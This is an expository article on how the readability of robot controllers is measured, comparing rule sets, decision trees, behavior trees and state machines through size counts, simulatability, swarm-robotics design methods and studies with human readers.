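# Measuring the readability of robot controllers: size counts and human simulatability tests

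## Readable robot controllers and what it means to understand one

A robot controller is the rule that maps what a robot senses, and any memory it keeps, to its next action. Machine-learning researchers usually call it a policy. Engineers write some controllers by hand and produce others by automatic design, in which a computer searches among candidate controllers, tests them (mostly in simulation) and keeps whatever scores best on the mission. Ligot, Kuckling and colleagues (2020), in *Automatic modular design of robot swarms using behavior trees*, used automatic design to produce controllers for groups of small wheeled robots. Many controllers are neural networks, long arrays of numbers that nobody can follow by eye. Others are short lists of rules or diagrams of labelled boxes, and roboticists often call such controllers readable, interpretable or transparent.

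Readable controllers have practical uses. A technician may need to know why a robot stopped, an inspector whether it could hit someone, and a programmer where to add a new behavior. But researchers often call a controller readable based on its notation alone, or on a size metric, which is a count of parts such as nodes, states or rules. They use size metrics as a proxy for understanding. Finding out whether people understand smaller controllers better requires giving people controllers and testing what they can do with them.

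### One controller in four notations

In a foraging task, robots look for objects and carry them to a collection point, the nest. Jones, Winfield and colleagues, in *Onboard Evolution of Understandable Swarm Behaviors*, a 2019 study of a nine-robot swarm, describe foraging as a canonical problem because it packs navigation, object recognition and transport into one job. Take a single foraging robot whose gripper closes on any food it touches and opens at the nest, so that the controller only has to decide how to drive. Three lines are enough:

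1. If an obstacle is ahead, turn.
2. Otherwise, if carrying food, go to the nest.
3. Otherwise, wander.

This is a rule set, a list of "if condition, then action" statements. The order matters here because the robot checks the rules from the top and takes the action of the first one whose condition holds. It repeats this at each step, perhaps ten times a second.

A decision tree is a tree of yes-or-no tests whose end points, or leaves, are actions. The same controller then looks like this:

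```
obstacle ahead?
    yes: turn
    no:  carrying food?
             yes: go to the nest
             no:  wander
```

A behavior tree also branches, but its inner nodes do a different job. In the standard account, which Colledanchise and Ögren (2017), in *Behavior Trees in Robotics and AI*, set out at length, the root sends a signal called a tick down the tree at every step, and each node that receives the tick returns success, failure or running. A Sequence node ticks its children from left to right and stops at the first that fails or is still running. A Fallback node stops at the first that succeeds or is still running. For the foraging robot:

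```
Fallback
    Sequence:  obstacle ahead?   turn
    Sequence:  carrying food?    go to the nest
    wander
```

If there is no obstacle, the condition in the upper Sequence fails, so the Sequence fails and the Fallback moves on to the next one.

A finite-state machine consists of states, one active at a time, and conditions for moving between them. The foraging robot needs states for turning, going to the nest and wandering. It switches to turning from either of the other two states when an obstacle appears. When the way is clear, it switches from turning to going to the nest if it has food, or to wandering if it doesn't. Two more transitions let it switch between going to the nest and wandering. The active state is a kind of memory, but this robot doesn't need it because its current sensor readings already determine its action.

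All four versions behave identically, but the controller takes three rules, five decision-tree nodes, eight behavior-tree nodes, or three states with six transitions to write. The notations get about equal praise for readability. Colledanchise and Ögren count human readability among the advantages of behavior trees, crediting their tree structure and modularity, but they also describe state machines as intuitive and easy to understand, and decision trees as straightforward to understand. *A Survey of Behavior Trees in Robotics and AI* (2020) mentions a foraging swarm whose designers chose behavior trees because they are transparent to a human observer. These judgments come from experienced people and may well be right, but they are not enough to rank the notations or to tell at what size a controller stops being readable.

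### Simulatability

Most of this literature takes its definition of simulatability from *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016), an essay on what people mean when they call a machine-learning model interpretable. Lipton calls a model simulatable, in the strictest sense, if a person can contemplate the whole model at once. To understand it fully, a person should be able to take an input and, in reasonable time, step through every calculation that leads to the output. Lipton concedes that "reasonable" is subjective, but thinks the limits of human cognition keep the disagreement within several orders of magnitude.

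Reading a whole controller is a different task from working through one of its outputs, and Lipton suggests that simulatability may divide into two types accordingly. In a full decision tree of depth *d*, each decision takes *d* tests, while the whole tree has 2^(*d*+1) − 1 nodes. At depth 2, that is two tests and seven nodes. At depth 10, it is ten tests, which a patient person can do by hand, and 2,047 nodes, which hardly anyone could hold in mind. In a rule list, a reader may have to check every condition before reaching the last line, so the work per output can grow as fast as the list. In a state machine, the reader checks only the transitions that leave the active state, but must first know which state is active.

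A node count indicates how hard a controller is to read in full, but it can be almost useless for judging how hard it is to work through one output. Lipton also concludes that no model class is intrinsically interpretable, and that a deep decision tree or an unwieldy rule list may be less transparent than a compact neural network. People who favor rules and trees do not always mention this.

The definition is still in use, often without any human readers involved. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) limits the depth of decision trees to keep them simulatable. *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs* (Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues, 2025) applies both of Lipton's senses to controllers. It uses the time taken to compute one action as a proxy for working through an output, and the program's size in bytes as a proxy for reading the whole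 program.

### What a reader might have to do

Lipton wrote mainly about supervised learning, where a model learns from labelled examples and gives one answer to one input. A controller acts repeatedly, and each action changes what the robot senses next. "Understanding" a controller therefore covers at least four tasks, and a person could be good at one and poor at another.

Step prediction means saying which action the controller takes in one given situation. Suppose the foraging robot has food in its gripper and an obstacle ahead. In the rule set, line 1 applies, so the robot turns, and the reader never gets to the line about food. In the behavior tree, the Fallback ticks the upper Sequence, the obstacle condition succeeds, the turning action returns running, and the tick goes no further. In the state machine, a reader who knows that the robot was heading for the nest finds the transition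 for an obstacle and moves to the turning state. A reader who sees "carrying food" but overlooks the "otherwise" in front of it may wrongly answer "go to the nest". Experimenters who record this error, and not only the percentage of correct answers, learn something about how people read priority.

In rollout prediction, the reader has to predict what happens over many steps as the controller acts on the world. Suppose a long wall stands between the robot and the nest, and "go to the nest" steers straight for the nest. The robot meets the wall and turns away. Once its path is clear, line 2 turns it back toward the nest, and so toward the wall. It may repeat this until the battery runs out. Each step is easy to predict and the controller is very small, but someone who has only read its three lines can easily miss the outcome, because it depends on the wall as much as on the rules. Kohler and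 colleagues touch on this difference when they note that a human operator might have to read a controller repeatedly until the task ends, which a single-step measurement leaves out.

Checking whether the controller is safe requires a claim about all situations. For the foraging robot the inputs are few enough to write out:

| Obstacle ahead | Carrying food | Action |
|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | turn |
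| yes | no | turn |
| no | yes | go to the nest |
| no | no | wander |

Checking the table's four rows proves that the robot never drives toward an obstacle it has sensed. With 20 independent yes-or-no conditions, the table would have 1,048,576 rows, and the reader would have to reason from the controller's structure instead. Other safety questions, such as whether the robot always gets home before its battery dies, are about rollouts, so a table of single steps can't answer them.

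The remaining task is changing the controller. For example, the robot might now need to go to a charger when its battery is low, unless an obstacle is ahead. The rule set needs one new line between lines 1 and 2, because the robot would never reach it at the bottom of the list. The behavior tree needs one new Sequence in the corresponding place. The state machine needs a new state and six new transitions, and four of the six old transitions need an extra condition. Colledanchise and Ögren emphasize this difference, which is real, but it only measures how much there is to edit. An experiment would be needed to find out how often people get the edit wrong. Jones and colleagues made a change of this sort when they analyzed a behavior tree that their swarm had evolved and used what they learned to improve its performance markedly. However, they had designed the tree's building blocks themselves,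 so they were about as well placed to read it as anyone could be.

### Real tasks, simple tasks and proxies

Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, sort the ways of testing interpretability by how close they come to real use. Application-grounded evaluation puts real users on the real task: technicians who maintain foraging robots would diagnose actual faults, with and without the controller in front of them. It gives the strongest evidence and costs the most. Human-grounded evaluation keeps the people but simplifies the task, so that volunteers with no special training can take part. Step prediction is a case of what Doshi-Velez and Kim call forward simulation. They also propose counterfactual simulation, where the reader sees an input and an output and has to say what must change to get a different output. (For the robot that is turning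 with food in its gripper, removing the obstacle would send it to the nest.)

Functionally-grounded evaluation uses a formal quantity, such as a tree's depth or number of nodes, as a proxy instead of testing people. Doshi-Velez and Kim accept this evidence mainly where somebody has already validated the class of model, or the quantity, with human readers, and they ask that the claim match the evaluation. *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning* (2026) reports shrinking a decision tree from eight leaves to six with unchanged performance on a pole-balancing task. By Doshi-Velez and Kim's standard, this supports the claim that the tree is smaller but not, by itself, the claim that it is easier to understand. The paper states that controlled user studies remain necessary.

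Doshi-Velez and Kim listed the question of which proxies suit which real tasks as an open problem. They also guessed at why a simple size count might mislead. Experts group details into larger familiar units, and may prefer a somewhat bigger model that confirms known facts to a smaller, more opaque one. The time available also matters, since an operator with only seconds has different needs from an engineer with an afternoon.

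Few researchers do the tests with people. In *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025) searched a large database and found 18,254 papers on explainable AI. Of these, 253 used terms that suggested human involvement, and 128 had run some kind of human study. This 0.7% share is probably too low, because the search relied on words in titles and abstracts and would miss a study that described its participants differently there. Suh and colleagues point out that even a tenfold undercount would leave the share at 7%. They also cite an earlier review closer to robotics, by Wells and Bednarz, which covered explainable reinforcement learning, where a controller learns by trial and reward. Of the 25 papers in that review, 17 had no user testing.

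### How to read the experiments

A score is hard to interpret without its chance level, the score a person would get with no understanding of the controller. Guessing uniformly among the foraging robot's three actions is right a third of the time. *ReShap* (Qian, Guo and Zhao, 2026) includes the video game Ms. Pac-Man in a recent study of step prediction. That game has nine actions, so uniform guessing is right about 11% of the time. Uniform guessing is often too weak a comparison, however. If a foraging robot wanders in 70% of the test situations, a participant who always answers "wander" scores 70% without reading the controller. People may also predict a sensible action from their knowledge of the task, so a good design includes a group that sees the situations without the controller.

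Accuracy, time and confidence are separate results. Suppose readers are right 90% of the time with both a small controller and a large one, but take 10 seconds with the small one and 40 with the large one. Whether the extra 30 seconds matter depends on whether the reader is at a control panel or at a desk. Confidence may not match accuracy, since a short controller can look so obvious that people answer quickly, feel sure and overlook an "otherwise". Qian and colleagues measure understanding and trust separately by having participants work out actions from the controller in one task and rate their trust in game clips on a five-point scale in another. Suh and colleagues found many evaluations that only asked participants whether they thought something was explainable, which measures their opinion about understanding.

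A study can also fail to show an effect of size because the sizes it compares differ too little, a problem called restricted range. For example, a decision takes two or three tests in a balanced tree of six leaves and three in a balanced tree of eight, so readers would probably do about equally well with both. An effect can be similarly hidden when every controller is so easy that nearly everybody scores full marks, or so hard that everybody guesses. Finding no difference in such a study is little evidence about how trees of 8 and 128 leaves compare.

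Many of these experiments report that a difference was "not significant". A significance test gives the probability of a difference at least as large as the observed one if size had no effect, and researchers conventionally call the result significant if that probability is below 5%. Suppose 20 people each answer one question about a small controller and 16 get it right, while 12 of another 20 get it right for a large controller. The gap is 20 percentage points, but the 95% confidence interval, the range of true gaps reasonably compatible with the data, runs from about −8 to +48 points. The result is therefore not significant, but it is compatible with a very large effect as well as with none. If the true gap were 20 points, a study of this size would fail to find a significant difference roughly seven times in ten. With 100 people in each group and the same percentages, the interval would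 run from about 8 to 32 points. To show that size makes no practical difference, an experimenter has to decide beforehand how large a gap in either direction would matter, and then collect enough answers for the whole interval to fall between those two limits.

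## Counting the size of automatically designed swarm controllers

The measured size of a controller depends on the notation, so an experiment on size has to specify a counting method. The foraging controller has three rules, but its decision tree has five nodes (two tests and three leaves). Its behavior tree has eight nodes (one Fallback, two Sequences, two conditions and three actions). As a state machine, it has three states and six transitions, because each state leads to both of the others.

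People can also count the same notation in different ways. The three rules contain two conditions as written, because "otherwise" stands in for the conditions above it. If the rules are rewritten so that their order doesn't matter, the second becomes "if no obstacle is ahead and the robot is carrying food", the third also needs two conditions, and the total rises to five. The size of the state machine might mean its three states, its six transitions or all nine parts. Software engineers also use cyclomatic complexity, which counts the independent paths through a diagram instead of its parts.

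There is no fixed rate for converting one count into another. Suppose a robot has *n* actions in order of priority, and only the last has no condition, as in the foraging controller. The counts then grow as follows:

| Notation | Size | 3 actions | 4 actions | 10 actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule set | *n* rules | 3 | 4 | 10 |
| Decision tree | 2*n* − 1 nodes | 5 | 7 | 19 |
| Behavior tree | 3*n* − 1 nodes | 8 | 11 | 29 |
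| State machine | *n* states, *n*(*n* − 1) transitions | 3 and 6 | 4 and 12 | 10 and 90 |

The state machine grows fastest because the robot may have to switch from any action to any other, which takes ninety transitions with ten states. It is better suited to cycling through stages in a fixed order. Ten stages then need only ten transitions, while a rule set without memory can't do that job at all unless the robot's sensors reveal which stage it is in. The number of states alone therefore doesn't determine the size of a state machine.

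We can also count just the part of the controller needed to work out one action. In the foraging tree, the tick visits four of the eight nodes when an obstacle is ahead and six when the way is clear, whether or not the robot has food. In the ten-action version, it visits four of the 29 nodes to reach the top action and 20 to reach the bottom one. In the ten-state machine, the reader checks at most nine of the 90 transitions.

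### The size limits in AutoMoDe

In swarm robotics, many simple robots act on what they sense nearby. It is hard to work out which individual rules will produce the desired group behavior, so researchers often design the rules automatically. AutoMoDe (automatic modular design), a family of methods that Francesca and colleagues introduced in 2014, combines and tunes ready-made modules rather than searching through arbitrary programs.

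One of these methods, Chocolate, dates from 2015 and builds probabilistic finite-state machines, in which a transition may not fire every time its condition holds. Each state is one of six behaviors, such as exploring, stopping or heading for a light. Each transition is one of six conditions, such as standing on black floor or having many neighbors. Ligot and colleagues give its limits as four states and four outgoing transitions per state, so the largest machine has 16 transitions. Garzón Ramos and Birattari (2024), in *Automatically designing robot swarms in environments populated by other robots*, set the same limits for a newer method, Pistacchio. A Pistacchio transition must lead to a different state, which leaves at most three destinations. If a state has four outgoing transitions, at least two of them therefore lead to the same state.

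Maple, which Ligot and colleagues tested in 2020, assembles the same modules as Chocolate into behavior trees. The root is a Sequence with memory, which resumes at the child that was last running. Under it are up to four branches, each with a Fallback, one condition and one action, so a full tree has 1 + 4 × 3 = 13 nodes. The tree reads as a loop in which the robot does the first action until the first condition holds, then the second action until the second condition holds, and so on. A tick visits four nodes if the current branch's condition fails, and as many as ten if three conditions in a row succeed.

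These limits are meant to help the search and the controllers' performance on real robots. Francesca and colleagues conjectured that neural networks evolved in simulation do badly on real robots because they are flexible enough to fit quirks of the simulator. AutoMoDe therefore restricts what a controller can express. Ligot and colleagues gave Maple four branches to match Chocolate's four states, and did not claim that either kind of controller was readable.

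Maple's tighter structure limited the controllers it could produce. The number of possible Maple trees grows as |B|⁴|C|⁴, where |B| and |C| are the numbers of behaviors and conditions, while the number of Chocolate machines grows as |B|⁴|C|¹⁶. With six of each, that is roughly 1.7 million against 3.7 quadrillion, leaving aside the modules' adjustable parameters. When the search had 5,000 simulation runs, Maple's controllers foraged better. With 200,000 runs, Chocolate's were better because some of its robots stayed out of the nest while they looked for food. That strategy needs more than one condition that can end exploration, and in Maple each action has only one. Ligot and colleagues could write the strategy by hand once they allowed a "not" node above a condition, but their search, with 50,000 runs, did not find it. In 2021, Kuckling and colleagues extended this work to behavior trees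 for robots that communicate.

A count of thirteen nodes may understate how much there is to read. Maple's "explore" is a single node, but it contains a small program that drives the robot straight and, when it meets an obstacle, turns it on the spot for a random number of steps. The neighbor-count condition is true with probability 1/(1 + e^(η(ξ − *n*))), where *n* is the number of robots nearby and the search chooses η and ξ. With η = 1 and ξ = 5, the condition holds 12% of the time with three neighbors, 50% with five and 88% with seven. Even a reader who understands this node perfectly can give only the odds of the next action.

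Thirteen nodes may also be far more than the robot uses. In one variant of Maple, Ligot and colleagues let the search put either a condition or an action in any leaf. Maple's actions never finish by themselves, so once the tick reaches an action in a branch's left leaf, no node to the right ever runs. Many of the trees had "explore" in that position, and the robot then explored until the end of the run. These trees foraged about as well as a baseline that only explored.

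The 2020 experiments also included a neural network with 24 inputs, two outputs and 50 tunable numbers. Fifty is not many, but it can't be compared with 13 nodes because each output depends on all the inputs at once.

### Redundant nodes in evolved trees

Evolutionary search leaves more clutter than AutoMoDe because it can add almost any piece of tree anywhere. In *Evolving behaviour trees for swarm robotics*, Jones, Studley and colleagues (2018) evolved foraging controllers for a swarm of 25 kilobots, small cheap robots with 2 kilobytes of working memory. They set aside 1,024 bytes for the tree, enough for about 140 nodes of average size. To keep trees within this limit, they reduced a tree's score once it used more than 75% of the available memory, down to zero at 100%. The limit in nodes is approximate because a node can take from 2 bytes, for "move forward", to 23, for a random choice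 among four children.

The best tree had 24 nodes, and Jones and colleagues simplified it by hand to 18. They merged four nested Sequences into the one above them and removed two conditions. One was always true because it compared a reading with itself, and the other repeated a test from one step earlier. The robot moves between the two tests, so the reading can change and the 18-node tree may sometimes act differently from the original. The paper contains no check that the two trees behave alike.

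Some of their changes made the tree easier to read without affecting the count. The evolved tree's first condition compares "signal sent" with "food detected", which looks like a rule about communication. But no node in the tree sends a signal, so "signal sent" is always zero, and the condition only tests whether the robot is outside the food area. A reader has to look through all 24 nodes to discover this. The simplified tree replaces "signal sent" with zero, and the condition still counts as one node.

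One of the 18 remaining nodes is a left turn that can never run. It follows a test of whether the robot has moved about 59 millimeters closer to the nest in half a second. Jones and colleagues point out that this is physically impossible (their simulated kilobot moves at about 8 millimeters per second), so the test always fails.

The gap between raw and simplified counts was much wider in their 2019 experiment, which extended the approach to nine robots that were more powerful and evolved their own controllers while pushing a frisbee across an arena. The tree that came to control seven of the nine robots had 134 nodes, and Jones and colleagues cut it to 9 nodes, a reduction of 93%. This time they used automatic rules that leave behavior unchanged. For example, if one child of a Sequence always fails, the children to its right never run and can be removed. To check the rules, they simulated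 nine robots for 60 seconds with the original and the reduced tree and compared every position, sensor input and motor output. They also found that another evolved tree differed from this one only in branches that never ran.

Before simplification, the frisbee tree is more than five times the size of the kilobot tree (134 nodes against 24), but afterwards it is half the size (9 against 18). Comparing evolved controllers by size is therefore of little use unless the researchers have simplified all of them, preferably by the same method.

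The frisbee tree was not easy to read, even with only nine nodes. When the robot faces the frisbee, it steers by a vector that combines the direction of the frisbee, the nearest obstacle and a compass direction, with multipliers of 20.7 and 6.5. Jones and colleagues write that the meaning of this behavior is not immediately clear. They worked it out by comparing how large each term could get, and then simulated one robot and two robots. The simulations showed that two robots could push the frisbee steadily although neither could do it alone. Whether robots can do this is a rollout question, and even the people who built the system could not answer it just by reading the tree.

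### Small programs that do part of the job

In the kilobot and AutoMoDe experiments, every robot runs the same controller, so one count describes the swarm. In Neupane and Goodrich's 2019 conference paper, *Learning Swarm Behaviors using Grammatical Evolution and Behavior Trees*, each of 100 simulated robots evolves its own tree. Grammatical evolution searches among the node combinations that a grammar allows, and their grammar allows trees of any depth. Part of the score rewards trees that contain many different behaviors, which if anything favors larger trees.

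They began with 28 basic behaviors, but the search rarely found useful combinations. They then bundled some behaviors together, which left 21. For example, "MoveTowards" is a Sequence of three basic behaviors that now appears in the tree as one node instead of four. Such bundling may well help a reader who knows the bundle, but the robot still runs the same steps.

In *Efficiently Evolving Swarm Behaviors Using Grammatical Evolution with PPA-Style Behavior Trees*, Neupane and Goodrich (2022) put the same two checks before each action, first whether the goal is already met and then whether the robot is able to act. In the simplest case this structure takes five nodes, compared with three in the 2019 version. They kept a depth limit of 10, which applies to the expansion of the grammar and so only indirectly to the finished tree. The new method succeeded in 75% of 64 runs, compared with 9.3%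 for the old one.

In 100 evolution experiments, Neupane and Goodrich collected 3,235 different programs, and 97.8% of them contained only one wrapped action. Foraging needs at least four: finding the food, picking it up, bringing it back and dropping it. The swarm could still forage because the robots kept exchanging and replacing programs as they worked. When Neupane and Goodrich froze the best programs and gave the robots a mixture of them, the swarm brought back less than 1% of the food. Frozen mixtures of the older method's more complicated trees often succeeded.

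Each of the small programs would probably be easy to read, but a person who had read only one would understand roughly a quarter of the job and would not know when the robot would switch to another part. With this method, a reader has to understand the whole stream of programs, and the node count of one program is little help in judging how hard that is. In a 2024 follow-up, Neupane and Goodrich combined several such behaviors in a controller so that a fixed population could withstand disturbances without further evolution.

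### Recovering a controller from a video

Alharthi, Abdallah and Hauert (2022), in *Automatic Extraction of Understandable Controllers from Video Observations of Swarm behaviors*, started from the movements of a swarm and searched for a behavior tree that would reproduce them. Each tree has four nodes, one Sequence and three leaves. Each leaf is one of nine kinds of movement, such as approaching neighbors or heading north-east. The trees have no conditions, so the robot uses the whole tree at every step.

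To test the method, they generated 100 random trees, simulated 20 robots running each one, and gave the search only the resulting movements. The search returned exactly the original tree in 75 cases. With four leaves it did so in 70, with five in 57 and with six in 43. Accuracy clearly fell with size, but an algorithm inferred the trees, and it worked only from the robots' movements. Part of the fall is probably due to the growing number of candidates. Ignoring order, there are 165 ways to fill three leaves from nine types and 3,003 ways to fill six.

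The search missed the random-movement leaf in 22 of the 37 trees that had one, and in 18 of those it chose "avoid neighbors" instead. Different trees can make robots move in nearly the same way, so a person watching them may also form a wrong but plausible idea of their rules.

### Claims about readability

Coppola, Guo and colleagues (2021), in *A model-based framework for learning transparent swarm behaviors*, are more cautious than most about behavior trees. They call the trees human-readable and mention one for a single robot that Scheper and colleagues adjusted by hand, but add that understanding a tree within a swarm takes careful experiments. Their own controllers are tables that give the probability of each action in each situation a robot can sense. They consider these controllers transparent because a model of how a robot moves from one situation to another lets them check by calculation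 for problems that could keep the swarm from its goal.

Garzón Ramos and Hauert (2024) argue in *Designing robot swarms*, a short position paper, that public trust in swarms will require technologies to monitor, explain and verify what the swarms do. They cite the video extraction method as an example of such work but do not repeat the experiment.

The table below lists the size limits and counts alongside the claims about readability. None of the experiments in the table required anyone other than the authors to read a controller and answer questions about it.

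| Paper | Size limit or count | Claim about readability | What the experiments scored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jones and colleagues, 2018 | About 140 nodes at most; best tree 24, simplified to 18 | The evolved tree is compact and understandable | Food collected; the authors read the tree |
| Jones and colleagues, 2019 | Penalty when less than half the memory is free; one tree 134, reduced to 9 | Behavior trees are human-readable | Speed of the frisbee; the authors read the tree |
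| Neupane and Goodrich, 2019 | Any depth; 21 behaviors | Behavior trees improve readability, by citation | Swarm performance on three tasks |
| Ligot and colleagues, 2020 | Chocolate: 4 states, 4 outgoing transitions each; Maple: 4 branches | None | Swarm performance on two missions |
| Coppola and colleagues, 2021 | Table of situations by actions | Behavior trees are readable; the new framework is transparent | Swarm performance in four case studies |
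| Neupane and Goodrich, 2022 | Depth limit of 10; nearly all programs had one wrapped action | Behavior trees are often more readable than neural networks and hierarchical state machines, by citation | Swarm performance on two tasks |
| Alharthi and colleagues, 2022 | 4 nodes; up to 7 in further tests | Behavior trees favor human readability | Trees that the search recovered exactly |
| Garzón Ramos and Birattari, 2024 | 4 states, 4 outgoing transitions each | None | Swarm performance, with controllers from three human designers for comparison |

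For the 2024 study, Garzón Ramos and Birattari recruited three designers, each with more than a year's experience in swarm robotics, to build controllers by hand. Five "shepherd" robots had to gather, scatter or herd ten "sheep" robots, and there were three kinds of sheep, for a total of nine scenarios. The designers built one controller for each scenario, using the same modules and four-state limit as Pistacchio. The controllers were scored on where the sheep ended up, and they did significantly better than a random walk but significantly worse than those of both automatic methods. The designers mostly had the shepherds move the sheep by getting close to them, and seldom used the robots' colored lights, which worked better.

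The study did not measure comprehension, since the designers did not have to predict what a given state machine would do, explain one or find a fault in one. It could not have shown how controller size affected the human designers, because all their controllers were limited to four states. Their scores also depended on how well they searched, and Pistacchio had 100,000 simulation runs for each controller it produced. A designer could have understood what a state machine would do and still missed a better strategy, or found a good one by trial and error without knowing why it worked.

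## Behavior trees compared with state machines, by metrics and by readers

Engineers can often write the same robot mission as either a behavior tree or a state machine, so researchers can compare the two notations without changing the robot's behavior. Iovino, Förster and colleagues (2024), in *Comparison between Behavior Trees and Finite State Machines*, did this using counts for a robot that fetches and delivers objects. In 2025 and 2026, other researchers asked students and practitioners how well they understood the notations.

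### Cyclomatic complexity and graph edit distance

Iovino and colleagues calculate cyclomatic complexity as *a* + *s* − *n* + 1, where *a* is the number of arrows in the diagram, *n* is the number of nodes and *s* is the number of terminal nodes, at which the controller finishes. The foraging state machine has six transitions (arrows) and three states (nodes). It has no terminal node because the robot never stops foraging, so its cyclomatic complexity is 6 + 0 − 3 + 1 = 4.

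In this machine, that number is also the number of independent loops. Three loops go back and forth between a pair of states, and the fourth goes around all three states in a circle. Going around the other way isn't a fifth independent loop, because it is a combination of the other four.

Following an earlier analysis, Iovino and colleagues convert a behavior tree into a graph with one entry and one exit before they apply the formula, so every behavior tree gets a complexity of 1. Without this conversion, the foraging tree, with seven edges, five leaves and eight nodes, would get 7 + 5 − 8 + 1 = 5, slightly more than the state machine. Iovino and colleagues use the metric to measure modularity, meaning how easily engineers can change or reuse one part without touching the rest, and a constant value may be reasonable for that purpose. But it can't measure reading effort, because a tree of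 eight nodes gets the same value as a tree of 80.

Graph edit distance is the smallest number of nodes and edges that someone has to add, remove or replace to turn one graph into another. When the foraging robot gets its charger, the behavior tree gains three nodes and three edges, for a distance of 6, and the state machine gains one state and six transitions, for a distance of 7. The two distances are close because the controller is small. If the state machine already had ten states, each with a transition to every other, the new state would need 20 transitions, for a distance of 21, while the tree's distance would still be 6.

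The distance does not include the extra conditions on the foraging machine's old transitions, because their arrows stay where they are.

### One mission in two notations

Iovino and colleagues simulated a robot arm on a wheeled base. In the simplest mission, the robot takes a cube from a table to a delivery station. They extended this mission first with recharging when the battery falls below 20%, then with docking at the end. In a larger mission, the robot searches for five cubes and fetches them before it docks. The researchers added recharging to this mission too.

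Their state machine has one state for each action, an end state and a state called SELECTOR. When an action fails, the robot goes to SELECTOR, which checks the situation and picks the action to resume. This gives the machine roughly the same ability to recover as the behavior tree, and in simulation the two controllers made the robot behave similarly. The same was true on a real two-armed robot, which interrupted a delivery to recharge, then finished the delivery and docked.

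| Mission | Tree: nodes | Tree: nodes and edges | Machine: states and transitions | Cyclomatic complexity (tree, machine) | Edit distance from the row above (tree, machine) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fetch one cube | 14 | 27 | 24 | 1, 14 | |
| Add recharging | 18 | 35 | 32 | 1, 20 | 8, 8 |
| Add docking | 21 | 41 | 38 | 1, 24 | 6, 8 |
| Fetch five cubes and dock | 77 | 153 | 114 | 1, 68 | |
| Add recharging | 80 | 159 | 140 | 1, 92 | 6, 26 |

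(For the machine's docking edit, Iovino and colleagues also give a distance of 6. That is the net growth of the diagram, which gains seven parts and loses one.)

Whether the behavior tree or the state machine is smaller depends on what we count. If we count everything on the page, the state machine is smaller in all five missions. Iovino and colleagues also count active elements, the parts that a designer can manipulate, which are the tree's nodes and the machine's states and transitions. By this count the tree is smaller in all five missions, with 14 elements to the machine's 24 in the simplest and 80 to 140 in the largest. Leaving out the tree's edges is reasonable because they carry no conditions of their own, but a reader still has to follow them.

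Iovino and colleagues conclude from two earlier studies that complexity grows linearly with the task for behavior trees and quadratically or worse for state machines. Their own state machine grows more slowly than quadratically. With *M* actions, they estimate about 7*M* − 1 nodes and edges for the tree, and about 5*M* + 4 states and transitions for the machine. The machine needs another *M* − 1 transitions for every state that the robot must be able to enter from anywhere, such as recharging. With one such state, the machine is smaller than the tree when there are more than four actions. With two, such as recharging and an emergency shutdown, it has about 7*M* + 2 parts, slightly more than the tree. Growth becomes quadratic only if the number of such states rises with the number of actions.

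The edit distances also depend on how large the controller already is. Starting from the simplest mission, Iovino and colleagues tried four changes one at a time:

- Tucking in the arm after grasping took 6 edits in the tree and 5 in the machine.
- A slower, safer route for when the normal one fails took 2 and 4.
- Docking took 8 and 5.
- Recharging took 8 and 8.

The machine therefore needed fewer edits than the tree in two cases and more in one. The tree had a clear advantage when recharging was added to the five-cube mission, because the machine needed a new transition from nearly every state. The distance of 26 doesn't include the battery check that an engineer would also have to add to the program inside each of those states.

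Sizes are comparable only if the controllers can do the same things. The shortest state machine for the one-cube mission runs the four actions in order, with five nodes and four transitions, and has to start over if anything goes wrong. Adding recovery took 15 edits and brought it to 24 parts. A reader would probably find the short machine much easier to understand, but it is a worse controller.

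### Order and priority

Two trees with equal counts can also behave very differently. In the one-cube tree, before placing the cube, the tree checks from left to right that the cube is in the gripper and that the robot is at the delivery station. Iovino and colleagues show that if the designer swaps these two branches, the robot first drives to the delivery station with an empty gripper, then sets off to fetch a cube. As soon as it leaves the station, the precondition on the left fails and that branch sends it back, so the robot goes back and forth indefinitely.

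Both trees have 14 nodes and 13 edges, connected in the same way, and both have a cyclomatic complexity of 1. The edit distance between them is zero, because the graph does not record the order of a node's children. To find the fault, the reader has to predict a rollout, as with the foraging robot at the wall, and notice that the second step undoes the first. Every count is the same for the working tree and the faulty one, so none can indicate how many readers would find the fault.

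### Readability as a count of parts

Iovino and colleagues define readability as how easily a human operator can understand and debug the robot's behavior by looking at the structure. They call this hard to quantify and often subjective, and propose counting the graphical elements. They also argue that an operator has a clear idea of what a state machine can do next, because the transitions leaving the active state determine it. In a behavior tree, every tick starts again from the root and can interrupt any action, so operators would need more training. But a tree makes the hierarchy of the task visible, and designers can collapse a subtree into a single node. Iovino and colleagues conclude that state machines are more intuitive but become hard to follow as transitions multiply, while behavior trees take longer to learn. They recommend state machines for short tasks in controlled environments,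 and behavior trees for robust controllers that engineers may later change or reuse.

This account is plausible, but it comes from the designers of the controllers, and nobody tested it on operators. Part of the argument also fits poorly with the transition counts. The largest state machine has 115 transitions, but an ordinary state in it has only four outgoing ones: keep going, move on to the next action, report a failure or recharge. SELECTOR is the exception, with 25. Someone who knows the active state usually has four arrows to check, about the same as in the smallest machine. If the transitions made the diagram hard to read, they would mainly make it harder to trace whole missions or find the right state on a crowded page, and might barely affect how well readers predict the next step.

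The comparison extends one that the same group published in 2023. In a revised version, which a journal accepted in 2025, Iovino and colleagues keep the counts and add no test with readers. For a fuller analysis of metrics, they refer to *Evaluating behavior trees*, by Gugliermo and colleagues. *Adaptation Needs in Robotic Systems*, by Rostamnia, Filippone and colleagues (2026), lists later comparisons of behavior trees with other notations. One of them, from 2026, compares what four notations can express and what tools exist for them. The one that deals with comprehension is an experiment from 2025.

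### Students rate their comprehension

Dragule, Bainomugisha and colleagues (2025) reported that experiment in *Effects of specifying robotic missions in behavior trees and state machines*. They measured comprehension, correctness and usability for people who specify robot missions but are not professional developers. The participants were undergraduates. *Programming Robots for Activities of Everyday Life* (Dragule, 2026), a thesis summary that evidently describes the same experiment, identifies the tools as Groot, a graphical editor for behavior trees, and FlexBE, its counterpart for state machines.

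Participants rated both behavior trees and state machines above 3 on a five-point scale for comprehension, with a negligible difference between them. They rated state machines slightly higher for usability. Dragule and colleagues concluded that both tools need better interfaces and that users need more tutorials, as well as basic training in behavior trees, state machines, programming and robotics.

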